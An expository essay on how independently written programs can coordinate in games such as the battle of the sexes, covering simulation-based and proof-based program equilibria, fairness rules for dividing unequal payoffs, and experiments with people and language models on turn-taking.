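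They then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs against each other. The base games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins, and a player loses two points when the other takes a coin of their colour. The models wrote ten programs in succession, and before each new one they could study the opponent's previous program and the results so far. Their programs used the opponent's code most in the first round. After that, the models adapted mainly by rewriting their own programs between rounds, and relied less on programs that read the opponent's code while running.

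These experiments show that models can read and respond to strategic code, but in both games the difficulty is the temptation to exploit the other player. Neither game requires two authors to choose between equally good matches, and from the second round on, the models could read each other's earlier code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also mention MLGym, a benchmark in which models write code for the battle of the sexes. The opponents in MLGym act at random, so there is no focal point to find, and if an opponent picks each option with equal probability, a program should play its own favourite.

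The scoring rule in the informal experiment, like CliqueBot, required an exact match. When a prompt asked for the funniest joke, DeepSeek and Grok both wrote out the same one about two hunters, each in more than 400 characters. The two versions were almost identical but did not count as a match.

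## Whether reacting to behaviour removes the need for a shared text

Two copies of CliqueBot don't recognise each other if their source code differs by even a single space. Programs could avoid this by reacting to each other's behaviour instead of each other's text. The two firms' programmers would then not have to guess what the other wrote.

Programs that react to behaviour are also harder to exploit. On AXRP, Oesterheld recalls an early Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which many programs looked for a particular word in the opponent's code. As he remembers it, the winner included such words in its code and defected anyway.

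A program can find out what another will do by running it or by proving something about it, so it can treat two opponents that act alike in the same way, even if their texts differ. Researchers call such programs robust, though Oesterheld says that nobody has turned robustness into a formal solution concept. Most of the results concern the Prisoner's Dilemma, where every author knows to aim for mutual cooperation. The pure coordination game is a harder test because it has two equally good outcomes.

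### Copying a simulated opponent

The simplest program of this kind runs its opponent and copies the result, but two such programs would run each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this loop by giving the program a small probability e of acting without running its opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, his program cooperates with probability e and otherwise acts as its opponent acts against it. He compares it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. He also extends the method to other two-player games. The programmer has to specify a fall-back action, for when the program doesn't run its opponent, and a response to the simulation's result.

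In the pure coordination game, the natural response is to copy:

```
1  WITH PROBABILITY e: play the fall-back action; STOP
2  Run the other program on this program's text
3  Play the action it played
```

When two of these copiers meet, the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on until one of them stops at line 1 and plays its fall-back action. Every other program in the chain then copies that action, including the first program. The chain contains (1 − e)/e simulations on average, which is 9 if e is 0.1 and 99 if e is 0.01.

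The following results for two copiers are new calculations, not Oesterheld's.

If both programs have the same fall-back action, they always match. The program that stops the chain plays that action, and every other program in the chain copies it. This holds even if the programs differ in spacing, variable names or values of e.

Now suppose that program 1 falls back on Left and program 2 on Right, that both use the same e, and that each draws its own random numbers. Let a be the probability that program 1 plays Left, and b the probability that program 2 does. Program 1 plays Left if it stops at once or if it runs program 2 and sees Left, while program 2 plays Left only if it runs program 1 and sees Left:

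a = e + (1 − e)b and b = (1 − e)a.

Solving these gives a = 1/(2 − e) and b = (1 − e)/(2 − e). The two final actions are independent, because each program ran its own simulations with its own numbers. The probability of a match is therefore

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) = 2(1 − e)/(2 − e)².

This is always slightly below one half, so the authors would have done at least as well by tossing coins. It is 49.9 per cent when e is 0.1 and gets closer to 50 per cent as e shrinks.

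A shared random sequence makes coordination worse, because two copiers with the same e and opposite fall-backs then never match. Suppose each copier reads the first number in the sequence and plays its fall-back if that number is below e. Otherwise, it deletes the number, runs the other program on the rest of the sequence and copies the result. If the first number is below e, both programs stop at once, one playing Left and the other Right. If only the second number is below e, each program copies the other's fall-back, so they swap actions and still differ. Each further number that is not below e swaps the actions again.

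These failures depend on the two values of e being equal. If program 1 uses e₁ and program 2 uses e₂, the same reasoning gives

a = e₁/(e₁ + e₂ − e₁e₂) and b = (1 − e₂)a.

With e₁ = 0.01 and e₂ = 0.1, program 2 is ten times as likely to stop on each turn, so most chains end with its fall-back. The programs then match about 84 per cent of the time with separate random numbers and 83 per cent with a shared sequence, nearly always on Right. Authors who don't mind which action they get could make such a difference in e likely by drawing e at random. If each picks one of 0.1, 0.01 and so on down to 0.000001 with equal probability, copiers with separate random numbers and opposite fall-backs match about 87 per cent of the time. This is like electing a leader by comparing random numbers in the two programs' texts, except that neither program has to look for the other's number.

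### Seeing the whole simulated history

A copier sees only one of its opponent's actions, so it cannot detect that the two programs have been swapping, but Cooper and colleagues designed a program that can. They could not just have it run more simulations, because if each program runs two others whenever it doesn't stop, the simulations multiply faster than they end. With e = 0.1, such a program has at most a one in nine chance of ever finishing.

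Their solution uses the shared random sequence to make all the simulations end together. The program counts the numbers before the first one below e. If this count, T, is 0, the program plays its fall-back. Otherwise it reconstructs T earlier rounds of an imaginary repeated game by running every program, including itself, on shortened versions of the sequence.

Suppose e is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. The third number is the first below 0.1, so T is 2. The program first runs every program on the sequence starting at 0.04, where T is 0 and each plays its fall-back. It then runs every program on the sequence starting at 0.35, where T is 1 and each responds to the first round. Finally, it uses the results of both rounds to choose its own action. A simulated program cannot detect how many rounds come after its own, so it cannot reserve good behaviour for when another program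 is testing it.

Many of these simulations are duplicates. If the programs repeat them all, the expected running time is infinite for small e, although they are certain to finish. If they store and reuse the results, the expected running time is finite, and for rules that are quick to compute it grows only as a power of 1/e.

Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these programs with any number of players. If correlated play can produce payoffs that give every player strictly more than their minimax payoff, then for a small enough e, some set of these programs is an equilibrium with those payoffs. In the battle of the sexes, the achievable payoffs include the 2.5 each that a public coin would give.

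Like Tennenholtz's theorem, this one shows that equilibria exist but gives no way to choose between them. Each equilibrium gives every player a rule for what to play in the first round and how to respond to every history. Two programs whose rules assign different meanings to the shared numbers can still fail to coordinate, and each may then punish the other's choice as a deviation.

A common rule can repair the copiers' mismatch. In the first simulated round, program 1 plays Left and program 2 plays Right. They stay mismatched if both keep their own action or both take the other's, so exactly one of them has to change. The rule "after a mismatch, play what player 1 played; after a match, repeat it" achieves this if both programs have a role index. The rule "after a mismatch, play Left" also works and needs only shared names. With either rule, the programs match from the second round onward,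 so they fail only if a program stops before seeing any history, which happens with probability e for the shared sequence. This calculation is new, as is the observation that the rules work equally well with separate random numbers. In that case, program 1 always plays Left, because every history it can see begins with the same mismatch, and program 2 fails to match it only when program 2 stops before seeing any history.

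The programmers must still choose the same rule. If program 1's rule is to follow player 1 after a mismatch and program 2's is to follow player 2, each program repeats its own action forever. The programs also cannot copy the players in Crawford and Haller's repeated games, who toss coins until they match and then repeat the successful choice. Cooper and colleagues' program replaces any simulated action that used private random numbers with a special symbol, which would hide the tosses. A program that left those actions visible would be simulating the other player's tosses with its own random numbers, so the two programs would have different histories and could settle on different matches.

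### What is lost without shared randomness

Cooper and colleagues also study the same kind of program without a shared sequence, so each program must simulate its opponents using its own private numbers. They prove that simulation then cannot reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem, even with more elaborate programs that take several samples.

In their counterexample, three pirates share 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14, but if the other two both hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does. Tennenholtz's programs can sustain cooperation by comparing texts and hiring lawyers whenever a text differs. A program that relies on simulation can use only what its opponents do in simulated rounds, which always come before its own round.

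This still allows a pirate's program to defect only in late rounds. Suppose pirate 1 defects from the latest round that it reaches with probability at least 3/4. The lawyers cost the defector 1, while an undetected defection gains 4, so the other pirates must hire lawyers at least three quarters of the time to deter it. They can detect the defection only from a later round, so pirate 2 must reach such a round with probability at least 3/4. But pirate 2 could defect from there too, so pirate 1 must reach a still later round with probability at least 3/4. This contradicts the assumption that pirate 1 defected from the latest round it reaches with that probability.

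The result affects the two firms less, because each of their matches is stable without punishment and the programs have nothing to detect. The firms do lose the public coin, so if each author submits one fixed program, equal treatment again gives each firm at most 1.25.

### Proving what the other program will play

A program can search for a mathematical proof of what its opponent will do instead of running it. Let a Left-prover be a program that plays Left if it finds a proof that the other program plays Left against it, and otherwise plays Right. Two Left-provers seem to be stuck, since each has to prove that the other's search succeeds before its own can succeed. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty the equivalent question for the Prisoner's Dilemma. After five minutes' discussion, around 95 per cent predicted that the search would end without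 a proof and the program would play its fall-back move.

They were wrong, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about programs and proofs. Löb proved that if such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. The system can therefore prove that its own proofs of P are reliable only if it can prove P anyway.

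The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be "if S is provable, then P". Suppose that S is provable. The system can check that proof, so it can prove that S is provable, and from these two facts it can prove P. By assumption, P is then true. This shows that if S is provable, then P, which is S itself. We have therefore proved S, and since S is provable, P follows.

For two Left-provers, let P be "both programs play Left". If P is provable, each program finds a proof that the other plays Left, so each plays Left and P is true. This implication is provable in the system, so by Löb's theorem P is provable too. Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs play Left.

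The argument requires only that each program plays Left if it finds the right proof, and that the proof system can establish this from each program's code. It does not rely on comparing the two texts, so the programs can differ in spacing, in the order of their conditions or in programming language. Critch and colleagues stress that their results do not depend on the language.

Real programs cannot search for proofs forever, so Critch and colleagues limit each program to proofs of at most k characters. They use a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches, which Critch proved in 2019, to show that the result still holds once k is large enough. With k = 10, a program cannot prove anything useful even about an opponent that always plays the same action. Oesterheld points out on AXRP that the two programs' limits do not have to be equal. Barasz and colleagues analyse a wider family of programs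 with unlimited proofs, but according to a note added to their paper in 2021, the limited versions still had to be proved.

In a pure coordination game, two Left-provers would match even without Löb's theorem. A Left-prover plays Left only if it has found a proof that the other plays Left, and since the system proves only true statements, the other does play Left. So they can't play different actions. Löb's theorem shows that both play Left if their searches are long enough. If both searches fail, both play Right.

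### A Left-prover against a Right-prover

An author could just as well submit a Right-prover, which plays Right if it can prove that the other program plays Right, and otherwise plays Left. Two Right-provers both play Right, by the same argument as before. As Oesterheld explains on AXRP, the theorem applies whether or not the label stands for something good. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two programs that defect if they can prove that the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, both defect.

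When a Left-prover meets a Right-prover, each plays its fall-back and they mismatch. One can show this with provability logic, which Barasz and colleagues use for programs with unlimited proof searches. The following calculation for the coordination game is new.

Let p stand for "the Left-prover plays Left", q for "the Right-prover plays Right", and □X for "X is provable". The Left-prover plays Left exactly when it can prove that the Right-prover plays Left, which is to say that q is false. The Right-prover plays Right exactly when it can prove that p is false:

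p ↔ □(not q) and q ↔ □(not p).

Suppose p is true. Then the system proves "not q", which by the second equation amounts to proving that "not p" has no proof. An inconsistent system can prove every statement, so proving that any one statement is unprovable also proves that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. So p is false, and q is false by the same argument, which means the Left-prover plays Right and the Right-prover plays Left.

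Each program would match the other's fall-back if it could prove that the other would use it. To prove that, it would have to prove that the other's search fails, which these systems cannot prove about themselves.

The result is harder to establish when the searches are limited, because a system can prove that a particular finite search fails if the proof can be long enough. With Left as cooperation and Right as defection, the Left-prover and the Right-prover correspond to two Prisoner's Dilemma programs, DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") and CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that DupocBot would defect and CupodBot would cooperate, but left this as an open problem. The programs' mirror symmetry doesn't prove that they play opposite actions, because the proof checker might treat the two labels differently.

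Duclaux and colleagues closed this gap by specifying a proof system in which the labels are interchangeable. Its axioms assign 0 to one label and 1 to the other, without specifying which gets which. Swapping the labels throughout a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. If the two programs have the same limit k, the search in one succeeds exactly when the mirror-image search in the other does, so the programs play opposite actions. DupocBot cannot cooperate while CupodBot defects, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent does, and the system proves only true statements. DupocBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates, for every k. Duclaux and colleagues also checked the proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics.

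The theorem applies directly to the coordination game because neither program refers to payoffs. Programs that prove things about each other can therefore match despite any number of differences in wording, but two such programs with the same limit and opposite fall-backs never match.

### More flexible provers

Critch and colleagues describe another program, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. This condition is weaker than DupocBot's, which requires a proof that the opponent cooperates. The program reaches mutual cooperation with a copy of itself and with DupocBot if the limits are large enough.

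Another new calculation shows that adapting this program to the coordination game does not remove the mismatch. One version plays Left if it can prove "if I play Left, the other plays Left", and otherwise plays Right. The opposite version plays Right if it can prove "if I play Right, the other plays Right", and otherwise plays Left. Both statements rule out the same outcome, in which the first program plays Left and the second plays Right. If the statements were provable, both programs would find a proof and produce that outcome, making the statements false. Since the system proves only true statements, no proof exists, so the first program plays Right and the second plays Left.

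An author can do better by having the program make two searches. It first looks for a proof that the other program plays Left, and plays Left if it finds one. Otherwise, it looks for a proof that the other plays Right, and plays Right if it finds one. If both searches fail, it plays a fall-back action. Two of these programs that search in the same order always match, even if their fall-backs differ, because Löb's theorem guarantees that the first search succeeds. If they search in opposite orders, then by provability logic neither can prove anything about the other's action, so both play their fall-backs and match if these are the same.

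Authors who toss a coin for each setting would therefore match three quarters of the time, compared with half the time for authors who choose at random between a Left-prover and a Right-prover. These figures are also new and assume unlimited searches. The extra search gives the authors a second chance to have made the same choice, but the programs still fail if both the order and the fall-back differ.

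### Copiers against provers

In a 2022 note, Oesterheld studies what happens when programmers use different methods. He considers four programs: the simulation-based program; DupocBot; the program that reasons about what its own cooperation implies; and PrudentBot, which also checks that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. With suitable settings, every pair of these cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and every pair is an equilibrium. The program that checks for an exact copy cooperates with none of them.

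This is good evidence that programs can be compatible without a shared text or even a shared method. But all four programs were designed to reach the same outcome, mutual cooperation. In the coordination game, authors may aim for different matches. The table gives the outcomes when the provers have large and equal limits, the copiers have the same small e and separate random numbers, and a prover accepts only a proof that its opponent is certain to play a given action.

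| | Left-prover | Right-prover | Copier, else Left | Copier, else Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Left-prover** | Both Left | Mismatch | Both Left | Both Right |
| **Right-prover** | Mismatch | Both Right | Both Left | Both Right |
| **Copier, else Left** | Both Left | Both Left | Both Left | Match about half the time |
| **Copier, else Right** | Both Right | Both Right | Match about half the time | Both Right |

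Oesterheld's note proves a result equivalent to the first match between a prover and a copier. If the Left-prover plays Left, a copier that falls back on Left is certain to play Left too, so Löb's theorem applies and both play Left. The match between a Left-prover and a copier that falls back on Right is a new result. This copier has some chance of playing Right whatever its opponent does, so no proof can show that it is certain to play Left. The Left-prover's search therefore fails and it plays Right, which the copier either copies or plays anyway as its fallback. The same two arguments, with Left and Right exchanged, cover the Right-prover.

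If each author picks one of the four programs at random, they match about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the two constant programs and two Followers considered earlier. All the remaining failures occur between programs that use the same method with opposite settings.

Proof also demands more of the other author than simulation does. A prover rewards only opponents whose behaviour it can verify within its limit, so, as Critch and colleagues note, a program with tangled code would get no credit for cooperating. Cooper and colleagues think that proving anything about a large neural network may be difficult or impossible, whereas a copier only has to run it. In response to the complaint that proof searches are slow, Critch and colleagues say that two programs would finish in a fraction of a second if both happened to try the right proof first. But which proof is right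 depends on how each author wrote the program, so authors who want to save time this way again have to anticipate some of each other's code.

### The program that stops first

In every match between a prover and a copier, both programs play the copier's fall-back. Similarly, when two copiers have different values of e, both usually play the fall-back of the one more likely to stop without looking.

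Provers with opposite fall-backs can also match if one searches much further than the other. Suppose the Left-prover checks only proofs of up to k characters and the Right-prover has a far higher limit. If the Left-prover's search succeeds, the other program plays Left and they match. If it fails, the Right-prover can prove this by checking that no text of up to k characters is the proof the Left-prover needs. This proof of failure may be enormous, but with a high enough limit the Right-prover finds it, concludes that the Left-prover will play Right, and plays Right too. The theorem of Duclaux and colleagues does not rule this out, since it covers only programs with the same limit.

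Stronger axioms have a similar effect. PrudentBot uses Peano arithmetic plus the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent, because it has to prove that some of its opponents' searches fail. If a Left-prover makes this assumption and a Right-prover does not, provability logic shows that the Left-prover can prove the other's search fails, and both play Left. If both make the assumption, both again play their fall-backs. Like the result for unequal limits, this is a new calculation.

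In the pure coordination game, such differences are welcome, since neither author minds whose fall-back the programs play. In the battle of the sexes, each author wants the other program to adapt. Suppose both firms submit copiers with their own favourite as the fall-back and e = 0.01. Each firm expects 1.25. If firm 1's author raises e to 0.1, firm 1 expects 2.5 and firm 2 expects 1.7. Raising e to 1 gives firm 1 an expected payoff of 2.97, but a copier with e = 1 never runs the other program, so it is Insist. If firm 2's author reasons in the same way, both firms get nothing.

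## Choosing fairly between unequal outcomes

Two programs that each hold out for their own favourite standard could match if they aimed for a fair outcome instead. Each program would calculate from the payoffs how often the firms should use standard A, and a shared lottery with those odds would then pick the standard. This helps only if both programs calculate the same odds.

### An even lottery

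Let p be the chance that the lottery sends both programs to A. In the battle of the sexes, firm 1's expected payoff is 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, and firm 2's is 3 − p. The two payoffs are equal only at p = 1/2, where each is 2.5. Their product, (2 + p)(3 − p), is also largest there. Their sum is 5 for any p, so every lottery, including the even one, maximises it.

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) treat such rules as welfare functions, formulas that score an outcome for both players together. A welfare function is impartial if swapping the two players' payoffs leaves the score unchanged. Stastny and colleagues conclude that all impartial welfare functions recommend a fair coin in this game, although the sum of the payoffs only allows a fair coin and doesn't favor it over other options.

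Symmetry leads to the same lottery. As with Left and Right in the pure coordination game, a rule based only on the payoff table must give A and B equal chances, because the table stays the same if the firms trade places and the standards trade names. This is useful here because the programmers are choosing among lotteries, and only one gives A and B equal chances.

The lottery gives both firms an equal chance of the larger payoff, but the final payoffs are still unequal. If the coin lands on A, firm 1 gets 3 and firm 2 gets 2, just as if both programs always played A. Someone who judges only the final payoffs, and doesn't mind which firm gets the larger one, therefore has no reason to prefer the coin to "always A". The only equal final payoffs are the zeros from a mismatch. A side payment of 0.5 would equalize the payoffs, but the game doesn't allow payments. The coin is therefore better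 only if an equal chance is itself worth something to the firm that loses.

### Taking turns

If the firms connect many times, they can also make their actual payoffs equal by using A in odd rounds and B in even ones. After ten rounds, each has 25. Tossing a fair coin in every round gives the same expected total, but ten tosses split evenly only about a quarter of the time. Taking turns is also stable because the firms match in every round, so a firm that departs from the schedule loses its payoff for that round and gains nothing.

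Turns need not be equally long. Arifovic and Ledyard (2018), in *Learning to Alternate*, point out that players who spend k rounds at one match and j at the other can reach many other divisions of the payoffs. For example, one round at A followed by three at B gives each player the same average payoff as a lottery with p = 1/4.

The programs still have to agree on whose favourite comes first. If each starts with its own and switches every round, they never match, like the deterministic programs stuck on one schedule in the Darwin Game. Arifovic and Ledyard saw this mismatch among simulated learners, which keep a stock of plans and discard those that would have earned little. Some learners began with a plan to alternate, starting with their own favourite. When one of these was paired with a learner without such a plan, the two were alternating properly by the end of 40 rounds in 91 per cent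 of runs. When both had the plan, the figure was only 61 per cent, because one of them first had to unlearn its starting point.

### Five ways to divide an unequal game

The agreement on an even lottery depends on the symmetry of the payoffs. Suppose that standard A is now worth much more to firm 1, while firm 2 still prefers B:

| | Firm 2: A | Firm 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1: A** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
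| **Firm 1: B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

With a shared lottery, firm 1's expected payoff is 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p and firm 2's is p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p. Raising p therefore increases firm 1's expected payoff by three times as much as it reduces firm 2's.

Most fairness rules measure each firm's gain from a disagreement point, the pair of payoffs the firms get if they fail to agree. Here we take this to be 0 for each firm, the payoff from a mismatch.

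The egalitarian rule makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible. Since firm 1's gain rises with p and firm 2's falls, this happens where the two gains are equal, at 1 + 3p = 2 − p, so p = 1/4.

An even coin ignores the sizes of the payoffs and gives each firm the same chance of its favourite.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, from 1975, gives each firm the same fraction of the most it could gain. Firm 1 could gain at most 4 and firm 2 at most 2, so firm 1 gets twice as much as firm 2. Solving 1 + 3p = 2(2 − p) gives p = 3/5, and each firm gets 70 per cent of its maximum.

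John Nash's bargaining solution, from 1950, maximises the product of the two firms' gains. Here the product is (1 + 3p)(2 − p) = 2 + 5p − 3p², which is largest at p = 5/6. At that point, a small change in p raises one firm's gain by the same percentage as it lowers the other's.

The utilitarian rule maximises the sum, 3 + 2p, so it always chooses A.

| Rule | Chance of A | Firm 1 expects | Firm 2 expects |
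|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payoffs | 1/4 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Even coin | 1/2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 3/5 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Nash | 5/6 | 3.5 | 1.17 |
| Largest sum | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Impartiality rules out every p below 1/4 but nothing from 1/4 upwards, where the five rules lie. For example, if the programs always play B, the firms get 1 and 2. At p = 1/3 they get 2 and 1.67, so the better-off firm still has 2 and the worse-off firm has more than before. If it makes no difference which firm is which, p = 1/3 is better. Stastny and colleagues similarly find that in unequal games, welfare functions can filter out unreasonable equilibria but still leave room for disagreement over the reasonable ones.

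Each rule has a drawback that the others can avoid. Equal payoffs reduce the combined payoff, since moving from p = 1/4 to p = 1/2 would raise firm 1's payoff by 0.75 and lower firm 2's by only 0.25. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule depends on options that nobody chooses. If a regulator forbade any p above 5/6, firm 1's maximum payoff would fall to 3.5. The rule would then select p = 10/19 instead of 3/5, even though 3/5 was still allowed, whereas Nash's solution would not change.

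Nash's solution can also leave one firm worse off when an outcome becomes more valuable to the other. If A's value to firm 1 rises from 4 to 10, firm 2's payoff falls from 1.17 to 1.06 under Nash's solution, whereas equal payoffs would raise both firms to 1.9. Stastny and colleagues list Kalai-Smorodinsky among the rules under which nobody loses when a payoff rises, but in this example it lowers firm 2's payoff from 1.4 to 1.36.

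Designers may pick such a rule for agents they control. For instance, *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (Shedlezki and Agmon, 2026) uses standard bargaining rules to choose among the equilibria of a route-planning game. But if two programmers cannot talk to each other, each has to guess which rule the other would pick.

### The disagreement point and the units

Even authors who pick the same rule can calculate different odds, for example because they choose different disagreement points. If both programs insist when they fail to agree, each firm gets 0. If they use minimax punishments instead, the firms get their minimax payoffs, which are 0.8 for firm 1 and 0.67 for firm 2 in this game. The gains are then 0.2 + 3p and 1.33 − p. Equalising them gives p = 0.28, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives 0.56, and Nash's solution drops from 0.83 to 0.63. Firm 1 had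 done well under Nash's solution partly because firm 2 would have lost a larger share of what it could hope for if they failed to agree, and the minimax payoffs reduce that loss.

Another reason is that payoffs have no natural unit. Suppose firm 2's author records the same preferences in units half as large, so that A is worth 2 to firm 2 and B is worth 4. Equal payoffs now require 1 + 3p = 4 − 2p, so p, the chance of A, rises from 1/4 to 3/5. If the author multiplies the original numbers by four instead, equal payoffs require p = 1, and the choice that maximizes the sum of payoffs changes from "always A" to "always B". The table shows the chance of A in each case.

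| Rule | Original numbers | Minimax payoffs as disagreement point | Firm 2's numbers doubled | Firm 2's numbers quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payoffs | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Even coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Nash | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Largest sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The Kalai-Smorodinsky and Nash rules choose the same outcome when one firm's payoffs are rescaled, because they use only proportions within each firm's own payoffs. The equal-payoffs and largest-sum rules compare one firm's payoffs with the other's, which makes sense only if a point is worth the same to both.

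Reading source code does not show how the two firms' gains compare. A program that maximises its expected payoff makes the same choices if its author multiplies all its payoffs by four. Firm 2's code can therefore show that the firm gains twice as much from B as from A, but not how its gain compares with firm 1's. The code may not even contain payoffs, only the odds its author worked out beforehand. The two authors could agree to take the numbers in some published table as they stand, but that would be one more convention for both to follow.

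People disagree about what is fair even when they can use money as a common unit. *Normative conflict and history dependence in repeated coordination games* (Romero and Zhang, 2018) describes a 1996 experiment by Kagel and colleagues in which two players bargained over 100 chips, each worth 30 cents to one player and 10 cents to the other. Some players wanted to split the chips equally and others the money, and they tended to favour whichever principle gave them more.

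An author who can choose the units has the same temptation. If both programs equalise the recorded payoffs, firm 2's author can halve the firm's numbers, which makes p = 0, so the programs always choose B. If both programs maximise the sum, quadrupling the numbers has the same effect. Rescaling doesn't change the outcome under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, but other lies can. Firm 2's author could record A as worth 0 instead of 1, which would cut Nash's p from 5/6 to 1/3 and raise firm 2's true expected payoff from 1.17 to 1.67. Stastny and colleagues assume that agents know each other's payoffs, but acknowledge that this may be unrealistic because people have reasons not to disclose their preferences honestly.

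### Two programs with different odds

Suppose the authors agree on the numbers, the disagreement point and the source of randomness, but not on the rule. Both programs read the same random number between 0 and 1, and each plays A if the number is below its own threshold and B otherwise. Firm 1's author prefers Nash's solution and sets the threshold at 5/6, while Firm 2's author prefers equal payoffs and sets it at 1/4.

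| Random number | Firm 1's program | Firm 2's program | Payoffs | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | A | A | 4, 1 | 1/4 |
| From 1/4 to 5/6 | A | B | 0, 0 | 7/12 |
| Above 5/6 | B | B | 1, 2 | 1/6 |

The programs mismatch with probability 5/6 − 1/4 = 7/12. Each firm would have done better by adopting the other's fairness rule. Firm 1 expects 1.17 instead of 1.75, and firm 2 expects 0.58 instead of 1.17. Firm 2's expected payoff is also below its minimax payoff.

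Sharing the random number hardly helps. If each program had drawn its own number, they would have mismatched with probability 2/3. With a shared number, two programs always match if they use the same odds, and otherwise mismatch with a probability equal to the difference between their odds. That probability is only 10 per cent for an even coin and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, but it averages 29 per cent if each author picks one of the five rules at random.

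These figures are for programs that apply their own rule without checking the other's source code. Members of a clique would use their fall-back action if the other program had a different threshold. In either case, the programs' authors have to choose between unequal outcomes, as they did with weighted coins.

Stastny and colleagues demonstrated this kind of failure with learning agents in 2021. They used a repeated game that pays (4, 1) if the players match on one action and (2, 2) if they match on the other. Maximising the sum of payoffs selects the first outcome, the egalitarian rule selects the second, and Nash's solution is a fair coin flip between them. Agents trained together did well. Agents trained separately did slightly worse if they maximised the same welfare function, and much worse if they maximised different ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, which had one obvious way to cooperate,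 separately trained agents usually cooperated.

Stastny and colleagues then gave each agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. When an agent detected that its partner was following a different principle, it drew again from its own set. Pairs then failed to coordinate only if their sets had nothing in common. But an agent that accepts two principles ends up following its partner's choice if the partner accepts only one. The agent that accepts fewer principles has the same advantage that Insist has over Follow. This method also needs repeated play, since the agents discover their disagreement when they fail to match.

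### Which principle people follow

Romero and Zhang tested three of these principles against each other. They had 144 people at the University of Arizona play five repeated games, each with a different partner. The games lasted between 67 and 142 rounds. If the players met at player 2's favourite, player 2 got 10 and player 1 got nothing. If they met at player 1's favourite, player 1 got between 10 and 50, depending on the game, and player 2 got nothing. If they failed to match, both lost 1.

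When the favourites were worth different amounts, only 46 per cent of pairs settled on one of the three principles. Twenty-three per cent took equal turns, 18 per cent gave player 2 enough extra turns to equalise the payoffs, and 5 per cent always chose the match with the largest sum. Another 5 per cent always chose the other match, and most of the remaining pairs never settled into a pattern. By contrast, players took turns in more than 80 per cent of repeated games in an earlier study by Kuzmics and colleagues, which Romero and Zhang cite.

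Inexperience does not explain the difference. In the first game of a session, at least 58 per cent of pairs settled on a principle when the two favourites were worth the same, but at most a third did when one was worth five times as much as the other.

The result for the largest sum may have little bearing on the two firms, because maximising the sum left player 2 with nothing in this experiment, while firm 2 would still get 1 in the firms' unequal game. The choice of equal turns by 23 per cent is also hard to interpret. With a mismatch as the disagreement point, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both give player 1 between 50 and 54 per cent of the turns, so the experiment cannot distinguish them from simple alternation.

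People often chose the principle that suited them. Players with the more valuable favourite tended to signal for equal turns, and their partners for equal payoffs. In one game, where the favourites were worth 20 and 10, two players held to these positions until the end and averaged 4.5 each per round. Equal payoffs would have given them 6.7 each, and equal turns 10 and 5. Like the programs with different thresholds, either player would have gained by accepting the other's principle.

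The choice also depended on which games players had already played. Half the participants began with equal favourites and moved to increasingly unequal ones. In their unequal games, 34 per cent of pairs took equal turns and 14 per cent equalised payoffs. For the other half, who played the games in reverse order, the figures were 12 and 22 per cent. Two programmers who have learned about fairness from different examples could therefore write different rules into their programs, even if neither was trying to gain an advantage.

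Arifovic and Ledyard examined what happens when players cannot see each other's payoffs, as may happen with programs whose code contains only actions. They ran four versions of a 40-round game, each with about 20 pairs. When the two players' favourite outcomes were worth the same, 40 per cent of pairs alternated by the end if they knew each other's payoffs, and 29 per cent did if they did not. When the favourites differed in value, hiding the payoffs reduced the share that alternated from 40 per cent to 5 per cent, and most pairs stayed at one match. The samples are small, and the classification used only the last four rounds, so it counted some pairs that took long turns as staying at one match. Even so, the results suggest that players find it harder to take fair turns when they cannot see each other's gains.

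### Language models and turn-taking

Early language models were poor at taking turns. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested models including OpenAI's GPT-4 in a ten-round game where matching on one option gave the two players 10 and 7 points, and matching on the other gave them 7 and 10. Against a simple program that alternated between the options, GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so the two matched in only half the rounds. GPT-4 averaged 5 points a round, but would have averaged 8.5 by alternating in step with the program.

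When asked to predict its partner's next move, GPT-4 did so correctly from round 5 onwards. When Akata and colleagues made it predict the move before choosing its own, it began to alternate from round 5. In an experiment with 195 people, those who played against this version matched more often and scored higher than those who played against ordinary GPT-4. Because the game was symmetric, equal turns also gave equal payoffs, so the models never had to choose between them.

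Predicting a partner's next move helps a player join turn-taking but gives it no reason to start. GPT-4 alternated because its partner was already doing so. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) proves that players who learn to predict each other, and who respond only to the predicted next move, eventually reach an equilibrium of the single-round game. They may then coordinate on the same option every round.

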